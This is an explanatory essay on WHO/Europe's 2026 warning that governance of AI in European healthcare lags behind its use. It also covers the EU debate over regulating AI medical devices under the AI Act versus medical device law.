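# WHO Europe's 2026 warning on AI oversight in healthcare

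## What Hans Kluge said in Lisbon

Health services across Europe use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, answer patients' questions and handle paperwork. Governance covers the strategies, laws, liability rules, guidance, training and monitoring that determine how these services choose, use and check AI tools. On 15 July 2026 Hans Henri P. Kluge, the World Health Organization's regional director for Europe, told a press conference in Lisbon that the gap between AI's deployment in healthcare and its governance is "the defining challenge of AI in health right now". He based this on a survey that 50 of the 53 countries in his region had answered.

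### The region and the powers of its office

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, has six regional offices. Kluge heads the European office, WHO/Europe, in Copenhagen. It covers the WHO European Region, which runs from the Atlantic to the Pacific, according to WHO/Europe's *Organization* page. Nearly 1 billion people live there, according to *AI for Health and Care in Europe* (2025), WHO/Europe's announcement of a ministerial meeting in Malta.

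The region has almost twice as many countries as the European Union because the two are legally unrelated. States join the EU by treaty and accept its legislation, whereas any state may join WHO, whose members draw the regional boundaries. WHO/Europe's *76th session of the WHO Regional Committee for Europe* page lists all 27 EU members and 26 other countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Türkiye, Israel, Russia and the five Central Asian states. Kluge's percentages are shares of countries, not people, so Andorra counts as much as Germany.

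WHO/Europe cannot make law for any of these countries. Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), WHO assists governments "upon request" and makes recommendations. Only the World Health Assembly, made up of all WHO member states, can adopt texts with legal force. A convention needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the states that accept it; a state that has not accepted it within 18 months must give WHO its reasons. Regulations take effect for every member that does not opt out in time, but the Assembly can adopt them in only five fields: measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic procedures for international use, the safety of medicines and similar products, and the advertising of those products. Rules on diagnostic procedures could conceivably cover some AI software, but national strategies, staff training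 and liability are not on the list.

The 53 governments meet in a committee that sets regional policy and supervises Kluge's office. The committee agrees programmes rather than laws. In October 2025 all 53 adopted the current programme, which WHO/Europe outlines on its page *Second European Programme of Work 2026–2030 (EPW2)*. Under it, the office supports countries "in line with their national strategies". Kluge can therefore publish comparisons, bring ministers together and offer help. His statement that every country needs liability standards for AI is advice that governments may ignore.

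### The statement

Kluge (2026) began *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* by saying that only 8% of countries in the region, or one in 12, had a health-specific AI strategy, meaning a national plan for AI in the health system. Nearly two-thirds of the countries were already deploying AI in diagnostics, and half had introduced chatbots that patients use directly for information, advice or administration. He was referring to this gap between the use of AI and its responsible governance when he spoke of the defining challenge.

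Kluge said that "the technology is working" and gave the example of Coimbra, in central Portugal, where image analysis helps clinicians find bone fractures and chest diseases faster. He complained that countries were poorly prepared for AI, but did not ask them to use less of it. One country in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four trains them once they are at work. Fewer than half had assessed whether their legal frameworks were fit for purpose, and almost 40% had no ethical guidance on AI in health.

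Kluge argued that the longer governments delay, the more people are harmed. He gave two hypothetical examples: a biased algorithm that leads to a wrong diagnosis, and a health worker who has learned to trust a system she cannot question and then makes mistakes outside her control. He cited no injured patient and no count of errors, so he gave evidence that governments are poorly prepared but only argued that patients suffer as a result. The word "irreversible" has even less support. It appears in the title of the published text, but Kluge did not use it in the speech or explain why a country that writes its rules late could not catch up. The Next Web still used it in its headline, *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*.

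Ana Paula Martins and Alexandre Padilha, the health ministers of Portugal and Brazil, appeared with Kluge at the press conference. The occasion was "Shaping AI in Health", a conference that WHO and the Portuguese health ministry organised on 15 and 16 July, after a technical workshop that opened on 13 July. According to the Government of Portugal's press release, *Lisbon to host WHO international conference on Artificial Intelligence in Health*, 37 countries from all six WHO regions were to take part, including India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Angola, along with the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. Kluge's figures covered only one of those regions. Portugal also had its own interest in the event because, according to the press release, it was seeking to host a WHO office dedicated to AI in health.

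Ministers and officials from Portuguese-speaking countries held a separate working meeting, and Kluge announced that WHO aims to launch a cooperation roadmap for these countries in Brazil in 2028. The Next Web noted that some coverage had already confused this plan with a global one. The planned roadmap is also separate from the one for the WHO European Region, which the region's 53 governments adopted unanimously in autumn 2026, according to *WHO-landen bereiken akkoord over routekaart voor AI in de zorg* (2026) in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health.

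Few of the Lisbon figures were new. WHO/Europe had launched the survey report in Valletta on 19 November 2025 with a press release warning that AI was spreading through healthcare without basic legal safety nets for patients and staff. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) gave the same numbers as in Lisbon. Four countries (8%) had a health-specific AI strategy, 32 (64%) used AI-assisted diagnosis and half had patient chatbots.

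Two more publications appeared before Lisbon. In April 2026 WHO/Europe issued a report on the 27 EU members, which the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC) presented in *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026), a journal article Kluge co-wrote, followed in June and states that the survey was open from June 2024 to March 2025. The most recent answers were well over a year old when Kluge used them to describe the situation "right now".

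In November WHO/Europe opened with the question of who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, but in Lisbon Kluge opened with strategies and mentioned liability only among the things he asked governments to provide. He also stated one finding slightly more strongly than WHO/Europe had, saying that 98% of countries see better patient care as "the primary driver" for adopting AI. WHO/Europe had reported it as the motive that countries cited most often, just ahead of relief for an overstretched workforce (92%) and efficiency (90%).

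### The kinds of AI in use

"AI" in these figures covers very different kinds of software. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by developers. Generative AI, a more recent branch, produces new text or images and underlies the chatbots most people know. The guide for policy-makers on the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Demystifying artificial intelligence in health* page covers both. A tool's purpose usually matters more for governance than the technique behind it, and the slides by Novillo Ortiz, WHO/Europe's head of data and AI, in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe* sort the survey's answers by purpose.

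AI-assisted diagnosis uses software to analyse images or other patient data and help clinicians detect disease. Its most familiar form is image analysis. A typical program is trained on many thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled. On a new wrist X-ray, it marks a likely fracture, and a doctor confirms or dismisses the mark.

Patient chatbots answer patients directly, with no clinician in between. A woman with a three-day fever might enter her symptoms and ask whether to see a doctor, while another patient might only move an appointment. A survey of whether countries have introduced patient chatbots counts both uses, although a bad answer about the fever could do far more harm.

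A hospital might run risk prediction software on its records every night to estimate which recently discharged patients are likely to return within a month, so that a nurse can call them first. If the program ranks a patient too low, she doesn't get the call, and nobody sees the error directly.

Administrative tools do clerical work, such as turning a recorded consultation into a draft letter for the family doctor. Most of their mistakes waste time and do little other harm. But a wrong dose in a letter that nobody checks could harm a patient, so the line between administrative and clinical software is less clear than it sounds.

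Novillo Ortiz's list also includes symptom checkers, surgical robotics and remote monitoring of patients at home, and other surveys of the field add drug discovery and epidemic tracking. In Lisbon, Kluge gave figures only for diagnostics and chatbots. The survey behind those figures counted pilot projects and informal use together with established services, so "deploying" overstates some of the use it counted.

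### The kinds of governance

Kluge's 8% refers to one instrument of governance, and it is important to distinguish it from the others. For example, a hospital might want to buy software that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer.

A health-specific AI strategy is a government's plan for which uses of AI in healthcare come first, who pays for them and which ministry leads. It might make lung cancer screening a priority and set money aside for it. It does not normally require hospitals or manufacturers to do anything. Many countries instead have a cross-sector strategy, which covers AI across the economy and may treat health in a chapter or a paragraph.

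A law can forbid the manufacturer to sell the software before showing that it works, and it can require the hospital to keep a qualified person in charge of the result. Software that its maker intends for a purpose such as diagnosis is generally a medical device in law, as a scanner is, so rules for medical devices may apply to it even where no statute mentions AI.

A liability standard is a rule for deciding who is legally responsible when an AI system contributes to harm. If the software misses a tumour, the radiologist relies on it, and the patient learns of her cancer a year late, the standard determines whether she has a claim against the manufacturer, the hospital, the radiologist or some combination of them. The rule may well be in a statute, but a country can regulate the sale of medical AI in great detail and still leave liability to its courts and their general rules on negligence.

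Ethical guidance is advice on good conduct, such as whether the hospital should tell patients that software has read their scans, and it usually carries no penalties. Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence on a product's safety and performance after it enters use. If the software started to miss tumours after the hospital replaced its X-ray machines, this monitoring should reveal the problem, which a test before sale could not have done.

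A country can have any of these without the others. Adib and colleagues found that four countries had a health-specific AI strategy and ten had developed new health-specific AI laws, so at least six had new laws but no strategy. On Novillo Ortiz's slides, the share of countries with liability standards for AI in health is also 8%, or four out of 50, but these are not necessarily the same four that have a strategy.

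Press reports have confused the lack of a health-specific strategy with a lack of regulation. In *Europe needs to catch up with the AI surge in hospitals*, a report for Euronews, Peseckyte (2026) wrote that Kluge had warned that in most of the countries regulations "are nowhere to be found". He had said that most lack a health-specific strategy, which is a different and much weaker claim. More than half of the countries in the region belong to the EU, which has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI in Health Digital Brief 2026* (2026) includes the Act in the framework that now governs uses such as medical imaging and the sorting of patients in primary care.

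Portugal shows the difference between the two claims. Euronews (2025) listed Andorra, Finland, Slovakia and Sweden as the four countries with a health-specific AI strategy at the time of the November report. Portugal was not among them, though Kluge thanked his hosts for their leadership on the subject, so it belonged to the 92% in his opening statistic. But a hospital in Coimbra that uses AI to find fractures is still subject to EU law on medical devices and on AI.

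## The WHO case for governance that keeps pace with use

WHO/Europe's case for more governance starts from the possibility that a hospital is subject to the law but has nobody on its staff who checks how its AI performs. Kluge gave the argument only a few sentences in Lisbon, but WHO/Europe's other publications supply most of the rest. The argument is that health services start to use tools before anyone has the job of checking them, and some of these tools are faulty or biased and lead to wrong diagnoses. Staff cannot question the tool, the injured patient has no clear way to get compensation, and people lose trust in the health system as a whole.

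### The steps of the argument

Suppose a regional health service gives its family doctors software that assesses photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. The developer trained the software mostly on pictures of pale skin, so it is less reliable on dark skin. The health service doesn't compare the software's assessments with later laboratory results, so nobody learns of the weakness.

Novillo Ortiz's slides partly support the claim that AI tools commonly enter care in this way. Only 12 of the 50 countries had minimum requirements for post-market monitoring, and only five of 41 had set up a new government agency to oversee AI. But the existing medical device regulator may oversee AI without a new agency, and a careful hospital may check its software even though no rule requires it.

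WHO/Europe warned in November 2025 that biased or incomplete data could lead to missed diagnoses, incorrect treatment or unequal care. For example, software could mistake a dark-skinned patient's cancer for a harmless mole. Few people dispute that this can happen. How often it happens is an empirical question, and the right comparison is with doctors working without the software, who also miss cancers. The software might halve missed cancers overall but double them among dark-skinned patients. A trial could measure both effects, but whether a health service should accept that trade-off is a value judgement.

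The patient's doctor could have overruled the software. Kluge argued that health workers often can't, because they have learned to trust a system that they cannot "interrogate". Whether that is true depends on the tool and the workplace, and the claim covers two problems. The software may produce a score without giving reasons, or the doctor may lack the training, time or standing to reject the score. A course on AI could teach her when to be suspicious, but it would not provide the missing reasons.

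If the patient discovers the mistake, she has to find out whether the doctor, the health service or the developer must answer for it. Novillo Ortiz warned in WHO/Europe's November press release that without clear legal standards patients "may have no clear path for recourse". What each country's law provides is a matter of fact, but the claim that somebody ought to answer for the injury is a value judgement that doesn't depend on how many people are injured. This part of WHO's case would therefore still hold if evidence showed that medical AI makes few mistakes, although it would be much less urgent.

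Kluge's last step, the loss of trust, is a prediction that he did not support with measurements. It is plausible, because a patient who hears about the missed cancers may distrust the family doctor who used the software and wait longer before reporting her next symptom. But trust can stay high if nobody finds out that a tool is failing, and patients would then be worse off than if they were rightly wary. Governments do not seem to see distrust as their main problem with AI. Novillo Ortiz's slides show that ten of the 50 countries rated trust as a barrier of major importance, while 24 gave legal uncertainty the same rating.

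Legal uncertainty gives WHO a second argument, which may persuade governments that care more about adopting AI than about its risks. Novillo Ortiz said in the same press release that clinicians "may be reluctant to rely on AI tools" if the legal standards are unclear. A hospital director who doesn't know whether she would be liable for the mole software's mistakes may decide not to buy it, even if it is good. On this view, weak governance harms patients by keeping good tools out of hospitals as well as by letting bad ones in. The argument supports clear rules, but not necessarily more of them, since a hospital's lawyers can be unsure because no rule exists or because several overlap.

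Natasha Azzopardi-Muscat, WHO/Europe's director of health systems, described the choice as "a fork in the road". She said that either AI will improve health, relieve exhausted staff and lower costs, or it could undermine safety, privacy and equal care. The mole software does some of both. Governments have to decide how much risk to accept for benefits patients could have now, and whether critics must prove that a tool is harmful or its users must prove that it is safe. Kluge wants governments to act before anyone has counted the injured. His position is reasonable, because a country that does not monitor its tools cannot count the injuries they cause, but no survey of government policies can show that it is correct.

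### Kluge's three demands

Kluge first demanded that governance keep pace with deployment. He said every country that deploys AI in health needs a strategy, liability standards and training for the people who use the tools.

Some of these measures fit his argument better than others. Liability standards would establish whom an injured patient could sue, and training would help doctors question a score. A strategy might name the body responsible for checking tools in use, but it could also be just a list of projects the government hopes to fund. None of the three requires anyone to test the mole software on dark skin before doctors use it, or to check its results afterwards, so a country could do everything on Kluge's list and still not notice the missed cancers. WHO/Europe had been more demanding in November, when Novillo Ortiz called for tests of "safety, fairness and real-world effectiveness"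 before AI systems reach patients.

Governments also rank the problems differently from Kluge, who opened his statement with the shortage of strategies. Only 15 countries rated the lack of a strategy as a major barrier, far fewer than did so for legal uncertainty or affordability.

His second demand was that no country should have to work this out alone. Cooperation makes practical sense because a small country may have too few specialists to evaluate every product its hospitals want to buy, and too few patients to detect a rare fault. If a larger neighbour has already found that the mole software fails on dark skin, it can easily pass on a warning. Kluge also appealed to fairness, saying that AI should serve everyone and not only those "wealthy enough to shape it on their own terms".

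So far, the cooperation WHO/Europe has organised consists mostly of advice and meetings. WHO/Europe (2025) announced a technical advisory group on AI for health. Kluge's office chose its ten members from 330 applicants, and they include officials from the French and Finnish health ministries, a specialist in health law from Amsterdam and the head of technology at a children's medical institute in Tashkent. The group advises Kluge on regulating, overseeing, monitoring and evaluating AI in health settings. It only has to meet once a year, so it can help write guidance but could hardly examine individual products.

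In June 2026 the office also signed a memorandum of understanding with Healthcare Denmark, which promotes Danish health expertise and products abroad. WHO/Europe's *No country should have to build its digital health future alone* (2026) describes the aim as faster cooperation on digital health, health data and AI across the 53 countries. Healthcare Denmark can offer useful experience, but it also has an interest in what the other countries buy.

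Kluge's third demand was a joint roadmap for the Portuguese-speaking countries. He mentioned Portugal, Brazil, Angola and Mozambique and argued that decades of academic exchange and technical cooperation had prepared them for it. Because they have a common language, they could also share training courses and test patient chatbots on the same Portuguese questions. The plan may be worthwhile, and it suited an audience in Lisbon. But it would do almost nothing about the gap in Kluge's opening figures, because Portugal is the only one of these countries in the WHO European Region.

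### Whether the gap could become irreversible

The title of Kluge's statement claims that the gaps may become irreversible, which goes further than any of these demands. Alain Labrique, a senior WHO official for digital health, said in Lisbon that a ministry can come to depend on suppliers whose systems it can neither inspect nor withdraw, and the best argument for Kluge's claim builds on this point.

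Dependence of this kind could develop through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose a ministry buys software that gives every chest X-ray in the country a first reading. The supplier connects it to the national image archive and updates it remotely, and the contract protects the test results as trade secrets. Because the software saves time, hospitals hire fewer radiologists. Five years later, doctors suspect that an update has made the software worse, but the ministry has no right to see the test results. A law now allows the ministry to withdraw unsafe products, but withdrawing this one would leave patients waiting months for a reading because too few radiologists remain.

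Late governance also makes a tool's effects harder to measure. Before a hospital installs a tool, it can arrange to compare patients who get the new service with patients who don't. Once every hospital uses the tool, that comparison is no longer possible, and the ministry may never learn how much good or harm the tool did in its first years.

But governments regularly regain control of products already in wide use. Medicines regulators take drugs off the market years after doctors have come to rely on them. A parliament can make access to test results a condition of continued sale, whatever the original contract said. Contracts expire, and a ministry can pay a second supplier to build an alternative. Replacing the missing radiologists would be possible, though slow, since each needs a decade or more of training. Kluge asked for rules now from governments that already use AI, which would make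 little sense if they could no longer regain control.

The reply shows that "irreversible" is the wrong word, but there is still a case for haste. Changing course becomes more expensive with each hospital that reorganises its work around a tool, and a small country with one supplier may be unable to afford it. The best protection would be a purchasing contract that lets the buyer inspect test results and leave, and requires the supplier to hand over data in a usable form. Kluge did not mention purchasing in Lisbon. A ministry could adopt a strategy, set liability standards, train its staff and still sign a contract that makes it dependent on its supplier. Kluge's call for cooperation is more relevant to this problem, because several small countries that bought together could insist on terms that none of them would get alone.

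### Delaying or rejecting a tool

A government can close the gap between AI use and governance by governing faster or by slowing use. Kluge asked only for faster governance, but some of the specialists his office consulted were also willing to consider slowing use.

Between October and December 2025, WHO/Europe ran a five-week online discussion on responsible AI in health, called a Knowledge Community, with researchers, policy-makers and digital health experts from 105 countries. WHO/Europe's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports that the participants concluded that the main obstacle to responsible AI was the weakness of the institutions that should govern it, more than the technology. They wanted countries to measure progress by their readiness to govern AI rather than by how fast they deploy it. They also held that ethics requires health systems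 to keep scrutinizing tools already in use and, at times, to be willing to delay or reject a tool they cannot govern responsibly.

The participants agreed on five urgent priorities: governance, data, validation, workforce capacity, and participation by patients, communities and frontline staff. Validation, meaning proof that a tool works as it should, is the one missing from Kluge's first demand. They argued that delay in these areas could be riskier than delay in adopting the technology.

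As a general rule this is doubtful, because waiting does much more harm with some tools than with others. If a health service postpones the mole software for a year to test it on dark skin, its doctors go on assessing moles as they do now. But a hospital with no radiologist at night may lose patients while it waits for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The participants' narrower point is easier to defend. If nobody can find out whether a tool works, or stop it when it doesn't, a health service has a good reason to refuse it, even when the supplier's figures look impressive.

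WHO/Europe cautions that the participants were not a statistically representative sample and that their views are not necessarily WHO's formal position. Most came from the European Region, and the largest group was from academic institutions. People who volunteer for five weeks of discussion about responsible AI probably care more about governance than the average hospital manager does. But the second-largest group was from the private sector, so the participants were not just critics of AI. The report is good evidence that informed people regard rejection as a legitimate option, but it cannot show how many health ministries or doctors agree.

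### The roadmap for 2026–2033

The region's 53 governments responded formally to Kluge's demand for cooperation within four months. Their assembly, the WHO Regional Committee for Europe, met in Copenhagen from 27 to 29 October 2026. It approved a strategy on healthy ageing and a roadmap for AI in health, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Υγιής γήρανση-οδικός χάρτης για ΤΝ στη Σύνοδο Επιτροπής ΠΟΥ Ευρώπης* (2026). ICT&health described the roadmap as the region's first common approach to AI in healthcare.

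The roadmap covers the years 2026 to 2033, and Novillo Ortiz presented its outline before the vote. Its vision is of a region that integrates AI safely into its health systems, with strong ethical and legal standards, a capable workforce and trustworthy data. He listed four strategic areas:

- governance and strategic leadership
- ethical, regulatory and legal frameworks
- data and digital infrastructure for AI uptake
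- capacity building, implementation and learning

Kluge's first demand fits this scheme. National strategies belong under governance and leadership, liability standards under legal frameworks, and staff training under capacity building. He made no demands about data or infrastructure. The word "uptake" shows that the plan is also meant to spread AI, and none of the four headings suggests that countries should use less of it.

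The plan is broad enough that a government could build a large health data centre, report progress under the roadmap and still leave its patients without any liability standard. Firm targets would make this harder. For example, the region could commit to raising the number of countries with liability standards from the four in WHO's survey to 30 by 2030. Novillo Ortiz's outline contained no numerical targets, deadlines for individual countries or budget.

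Like the committee's other programmes, the roadmap is a political commitment with no legal force, so patients and hospitals cannot rely on it in court. Health ministers can still cite it when they ask their finance ministries for money, and patients' groups can use it to press ministers who do nothing.

WHO's constitution obliges every member state to report each year on what it has done about WHO's recommendations, but provides no specific penalty for ignoring them. Members that fail to pay their dues, however, can lose their voting rights. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reported that in 2026 the United States lost its voting rights for the 2027 Assembly because of unpaid dues.

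A text that 53 governments can all accept also leaves them a lot of discretion. Brodie (2026), in *Monaco calls for stronger European health cooperation at WHO meeting in Copenhagen*, reported that Monaco wanted ethical principles to guide the development of AI, and wanted the technology to support medical professionals and improve care. Governments could agree to those aims whether they want stricter rules or fewer.

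Money may limit the roadmap more than disagreement does. Christophe Robino, who led Monaco's delegation, stressed in the general debate that WHO must protect its core responsibilities at a time of financial pressure. *Reshaping the WHO Regional Office for Europe*, a brochure that Kluge sent to governments, describes the office's plan to work "differently with less" after the United States withdrew its funding. The office may therefore have fewer people to help ministries with strategies and training just as ministries begin to ask for that help. Outside money can fill part of the gap. The European Commission, for example, co-funded the Knowledge Community.

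Most of the cost will fall on national budgets, because governments pay for their own regulators and staff training. WHO/Europe reported in November 2025 that only a quarter of the countries in WHO's survey had set aside money for their AI priorities in health. The roadmap also runs until 2033, longer than the arrangements that now support it. The advisory group's initial term ends in 2027, and WHO/Europe's current work programme ends in 2030.

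## The case for simpler rules and the case against loosening them

While WHO/Europe was asking governments for more governance, the EU was debating whether its rules for hospital AI already overlap too much. Software for AI-assisted diagnosis is generally a medical device under EU law, so the manufacturer usually needs a certificate from a notified body before selling it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The AI Act classes most of this software as high-risk, which adds further duties, though in 2026 these had not yet begun to apply to devices.

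In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that medical devices should no longer have to meet the high-risk duties directly. As with cars and aircraft, AI requirements would apply only after the EU had written them into the sector's own law, in this case medical device law. Device makers and technology firms support the change, but organisations representing doctors, hospitals and consumers oppose it. Several of these organisations repeated their objections in an open letter on 15 July 2026, the day Kluge spoke in Lisbon.

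### Industry's case for a single assessment

Device makers object less to the content of the AI Act than to having to satisfy two laws with one product. Their European trade association, MedTech Europe (2025), asked for "targeted adjustments" so that the Act would complement device law. After the Commission's proposal, the association's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) went further and backed a single assessment under device law, with the AI Act's requirements written into that law. The association points out that the EU's aviation safety agency already handles AI in aircraft this way.

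In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, an article for the association, Olbrechts (2026) gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for technology firms, makes more specific complaints in its *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics. A manufacturer that updates its lung cancer software must ask whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and whether it is a "significant change" under device law, and the answers may differ. The two laws also treat risk differently. The AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while device law allows a risk that the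 clinical benefit justifies. DIGITALEUROPE concludes that a manufacturer cannot follow both rules, which probably overstates the conflict. Software that flags every faint shadow misses fewer tumours but sends more healthy people for scans, and those scans are a risk too. Even a manufacturer who only wanted to minimise risk would therefore have to strike a balance.

DIGITALEUROPE also exaggerates the duplication. In one answer it writes that the two assessments "cannot be merged into one", but it later acknowledges that the AI Act lets a notified body for devices check both sets of requirements in the same procedure. The harder problem is finding such a body. According to DIGITALEUROPE, only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for devices intended to seek approval for AI Act work, and customers of the others might need a second assessor. A single law would remove the need for separate approval,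 but it would not supply the specialist skills to assess AI, which Olbrechts concedes some notified bodies lack.

Industry argues on moral grounds that delay also harms patients. MedTech Europe cites one survey in which half of clinicians had had problems with device availability since the current device law came in, and another in which half of hospital pharmacists called device shortages a problem for care. Both surveys cover devices in general, so they don't show that patients are going without useful AI. The second survey comes from the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists, which nevertheless signed the July letter against the Commission's proposal.

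The argument for simpler rules still has force. If the mole software works well, every month of paperwork delays some patients' cancer diagnoses, and nobody will record regulation as the cause. The delay is justified only if the assessor looks for something that earlier checks would have missed, such as the failure on dark skin. Much therefore depends on what the AI Act adds to device law.

Some industry requests go beyond procedure. In its position paper *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), the German digital association Bitkom supports the Commission's proposal but asks for further changes so that the AI Act does not class medical devices as high-risk by another route. Bitkom also objects to a rule in device law that it says systematically puts software into higher risk classes. Manufacturers can certify some products in the lowest class themselves, so loosening this rule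 could exempt some software from independent assessment.

### The case for keeping devices under the AI Act

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents 36 national medical associations, and the hospital federation HOPE replied in March 2026. Their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the EU did not design device law for "adaptive, data-driven systems". Such systems can inherit faults from their training data and get worse in use, so the AI Act sets explicit requirements for training data, human oversight and automatic logging of what the system does.

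This directly answers Olbrechts. Device law requires the mole software to be safe and to perform as its maker intends, but a good average result could hide its weakness on dark skin. An assessor who has to examine the training data for bias would ask how many pictures showed dark skin. A competent assessor might ask this under device law too, but CPME and HOPE argue that without the AI Act, whether assessors ask depends on how each notified body chooses to work.

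HOPE's support carries some weight because its own members would have to obey the rules it defends, since the AI Act also imposes duties on hospitals that use high-risk systems. Hospitals would also benefit, because they would learn more about the products they buy and the automatic records could help them in a dispute over who was liable for a mistake.

The July letter, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), added the signatures of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), the hospital pharmacists, a digital rights group and ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting. No dedicated patients' organisation signed it. The signatories argue that the EU has already dealt with the duplication. A manufacturer can prepare one set of technical documents and one declaration of compliance, and can report serious health incidents through the existing system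 for devices. They conclude that the Commission's proposal would remove protections and save little work.

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE insists that all the high-risk obligations would remain and only the procedure would change. The German Medical Association (2026) says the same proposal would free these devices from most of the AI Act's provisions, and the law firm Osborne Clarke calls the regime they would move to "light-touch". The two readings differ because the German Medical Association is describing the law on the day of the change, while DIGITALEUROPE is describing it after the Commission has written the AI requirements into device law. MedTech Europe wants legislators to give the Commission 12 months to do this, a deadline that was not in the Commission's own proposal.

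Even if the Commission acted on time, it might not be able to transfer every requirement. According to the July letter, device law offers no basis for hospitals' duties or for protecting fundamental rights. The signatories also predict that the Commission would "inevitably" weaken some of the other requirements, but they give no evidence.

Estimates of how long it would take vary widely. DIGITALEUROPE reports that the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, expects a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE itself calls any extra delay negligible because the EU has already postponed the high-risk duties, and it notes that certification companies earn money from additional assessments. Olbrechts acknowledges that "the transition risk is real" and writes that patients can't wait years for clear rules while doctors already use these devices.

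Opponents also object to dismantling the AI Act before anyone has applied it. That lack of experience is an equally good reason to distrust confident claims that the high-risk duties are useless and claims that they will protect patients. DIGITALEUROPE replies that if the structure is wrong, postponement only delays the problem for manufacturers by a year or two.

Some groups have wanted much stricter rules than those in the present law. In 2023 Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, and more than 30 other organisations and individuals called for stricter market approval of AI devices and for registration of every health AI system in a public EU database. The database would include even a chatbot that only reschedules appointments. By 2026 the doctors' and consumer groups were mainly defending what the EU had already adopted.

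### The Commission between the two sides

Both sides can cite the Commission. Its December proposal adopted industry's main request as part of a wider revision of device law. The revision could save medical technology firms up to €3.3 billion a year, according to an EU estimate reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Yet DIGITALEUROPE counts parts of the Commission among its opponents, including the AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments agreed on other amendments to the Act, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that these included no exception for medical devices. The December proposal was still under negotiation, so the July letter accused the Commission of reopening a question that legislators had just settled.

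Marco Marsella, a director in the Commission's health department, told the Lisbon conference that the EU's laws form one system and that the bottleneck is data, funding and doubts among the workforce. This fits poorly with the Commission's own proposal, which it justified by the friction between two of those laws. Marsella was also explaining why hospitals use too little AI, while Kluge was worried that they use it with too little governance. In *Shaping the Future of AI in EU Healthcare*, the European Commission's account of another event with Marsella, the organisers called the existing laws a "solid backbone" but asked for monitoring of AI in real use.

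The European Commission's own research partly supports Marsella. Its health department paid the consultancies PwC and Open Evidence to write the *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025). They surveyed developers, hospitals, health professionals, patients and regulatory experts between June and September 2024 and received 238 responses. Among those who answered the question, 21 of 32 developers called the complexity of regulatory approval a significant challenge (66%, although the study prints 62%), as did 14 of 25 hospital representatives and 23 of 47 health professionals.

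For hospitals and professionals, however, approval was one worry among several. In each group, as many people named data protection as approval, and 15 of 26 hospital representatives named AI's lack of transparency. Only developers named approval clearly more often than these other concerns. They were also the least concerned about unclear liability, with 7 of 32 mentioning it, compared with 20 of 47 professionals. The samples are small, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer, so differences of two or three answers are not meaningful.

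The consultancies mainly suggested common data standards, centres of excellence, better funding, local testing and monitoring of AI tools, and a catalogue of available products. None of these would repeal or merge a law. The study also gives WHO/Europe some support, because only 8 of 23 hospital representatives said their hospital monitored AI tools after introducing them.

### Evidence on delay and cost

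Certification under device law is slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the best figures, from a Commission-funded survey of all 53 notified bodies. In the July 2026 results, 92% of the notified bodies that had certified both a manufacturer's quality system and its product needed more than a year from contract to certificate. About half needed 13 to 18 months, and one in ten needed more than two years. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, found slightly shorter times among its 41 members. For a new certificate, 48% reported an average of 13 to 18 months and 31% reported a year or less.

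Both surveys combine software with every other kind of device, from syringes to pacemakers, so they don't show how long AI developers wait.

Notified bodies are responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the Commission's 2025 results, attributes 58% of certification time to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. In the previous round, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that manufacturers had asked 48 of 52 notified bodies to let them submit documents later than planned. Confusing requirements also produce incomplete files, so this doesn't prove that manufacturers are careless. The figures are also rough. Only 17 of the 53 notified bodies had a system that could supply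 data on certification times, and only 16 had one for costs.

The evidence on cost is weaker because much of it comes from organisations that want the law changed. MedTech Europe (2025) surveyed manufacturers and reported that certification and maintenance costs had risen by up to 100% "or more" compared with the previous device law. *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU’s IVDR and MDR compliance* (Law, 2025) gives the sample as 138 device manufacturers and adds that large firms were choosing the EU for a first launch 33% less often. DIGITALEUROPE puts the rise in costs at 260% but names no source.

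Four industry associations ran another survey in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in summer 2025. The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe’s MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing* reports that they surveyed 267 companies and concluded that device law was failing in its aims, including safety. One of the four, BVMed, says they wanted evidence "in support of a revision proposal". Companies with bad experiences had the most reason to take part, though those that did may have answered honestly.

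A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission makes industry's complaint more credible. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*, 17% of device companies had stopped making devices entirely and over half had cut their product range. The loss to patients is harder to judge. Some of those products were surely useful, but companies may have withdrawn others because they couldn't prove that the devices worked, and the EU had tightened the law partly to remove such devices.

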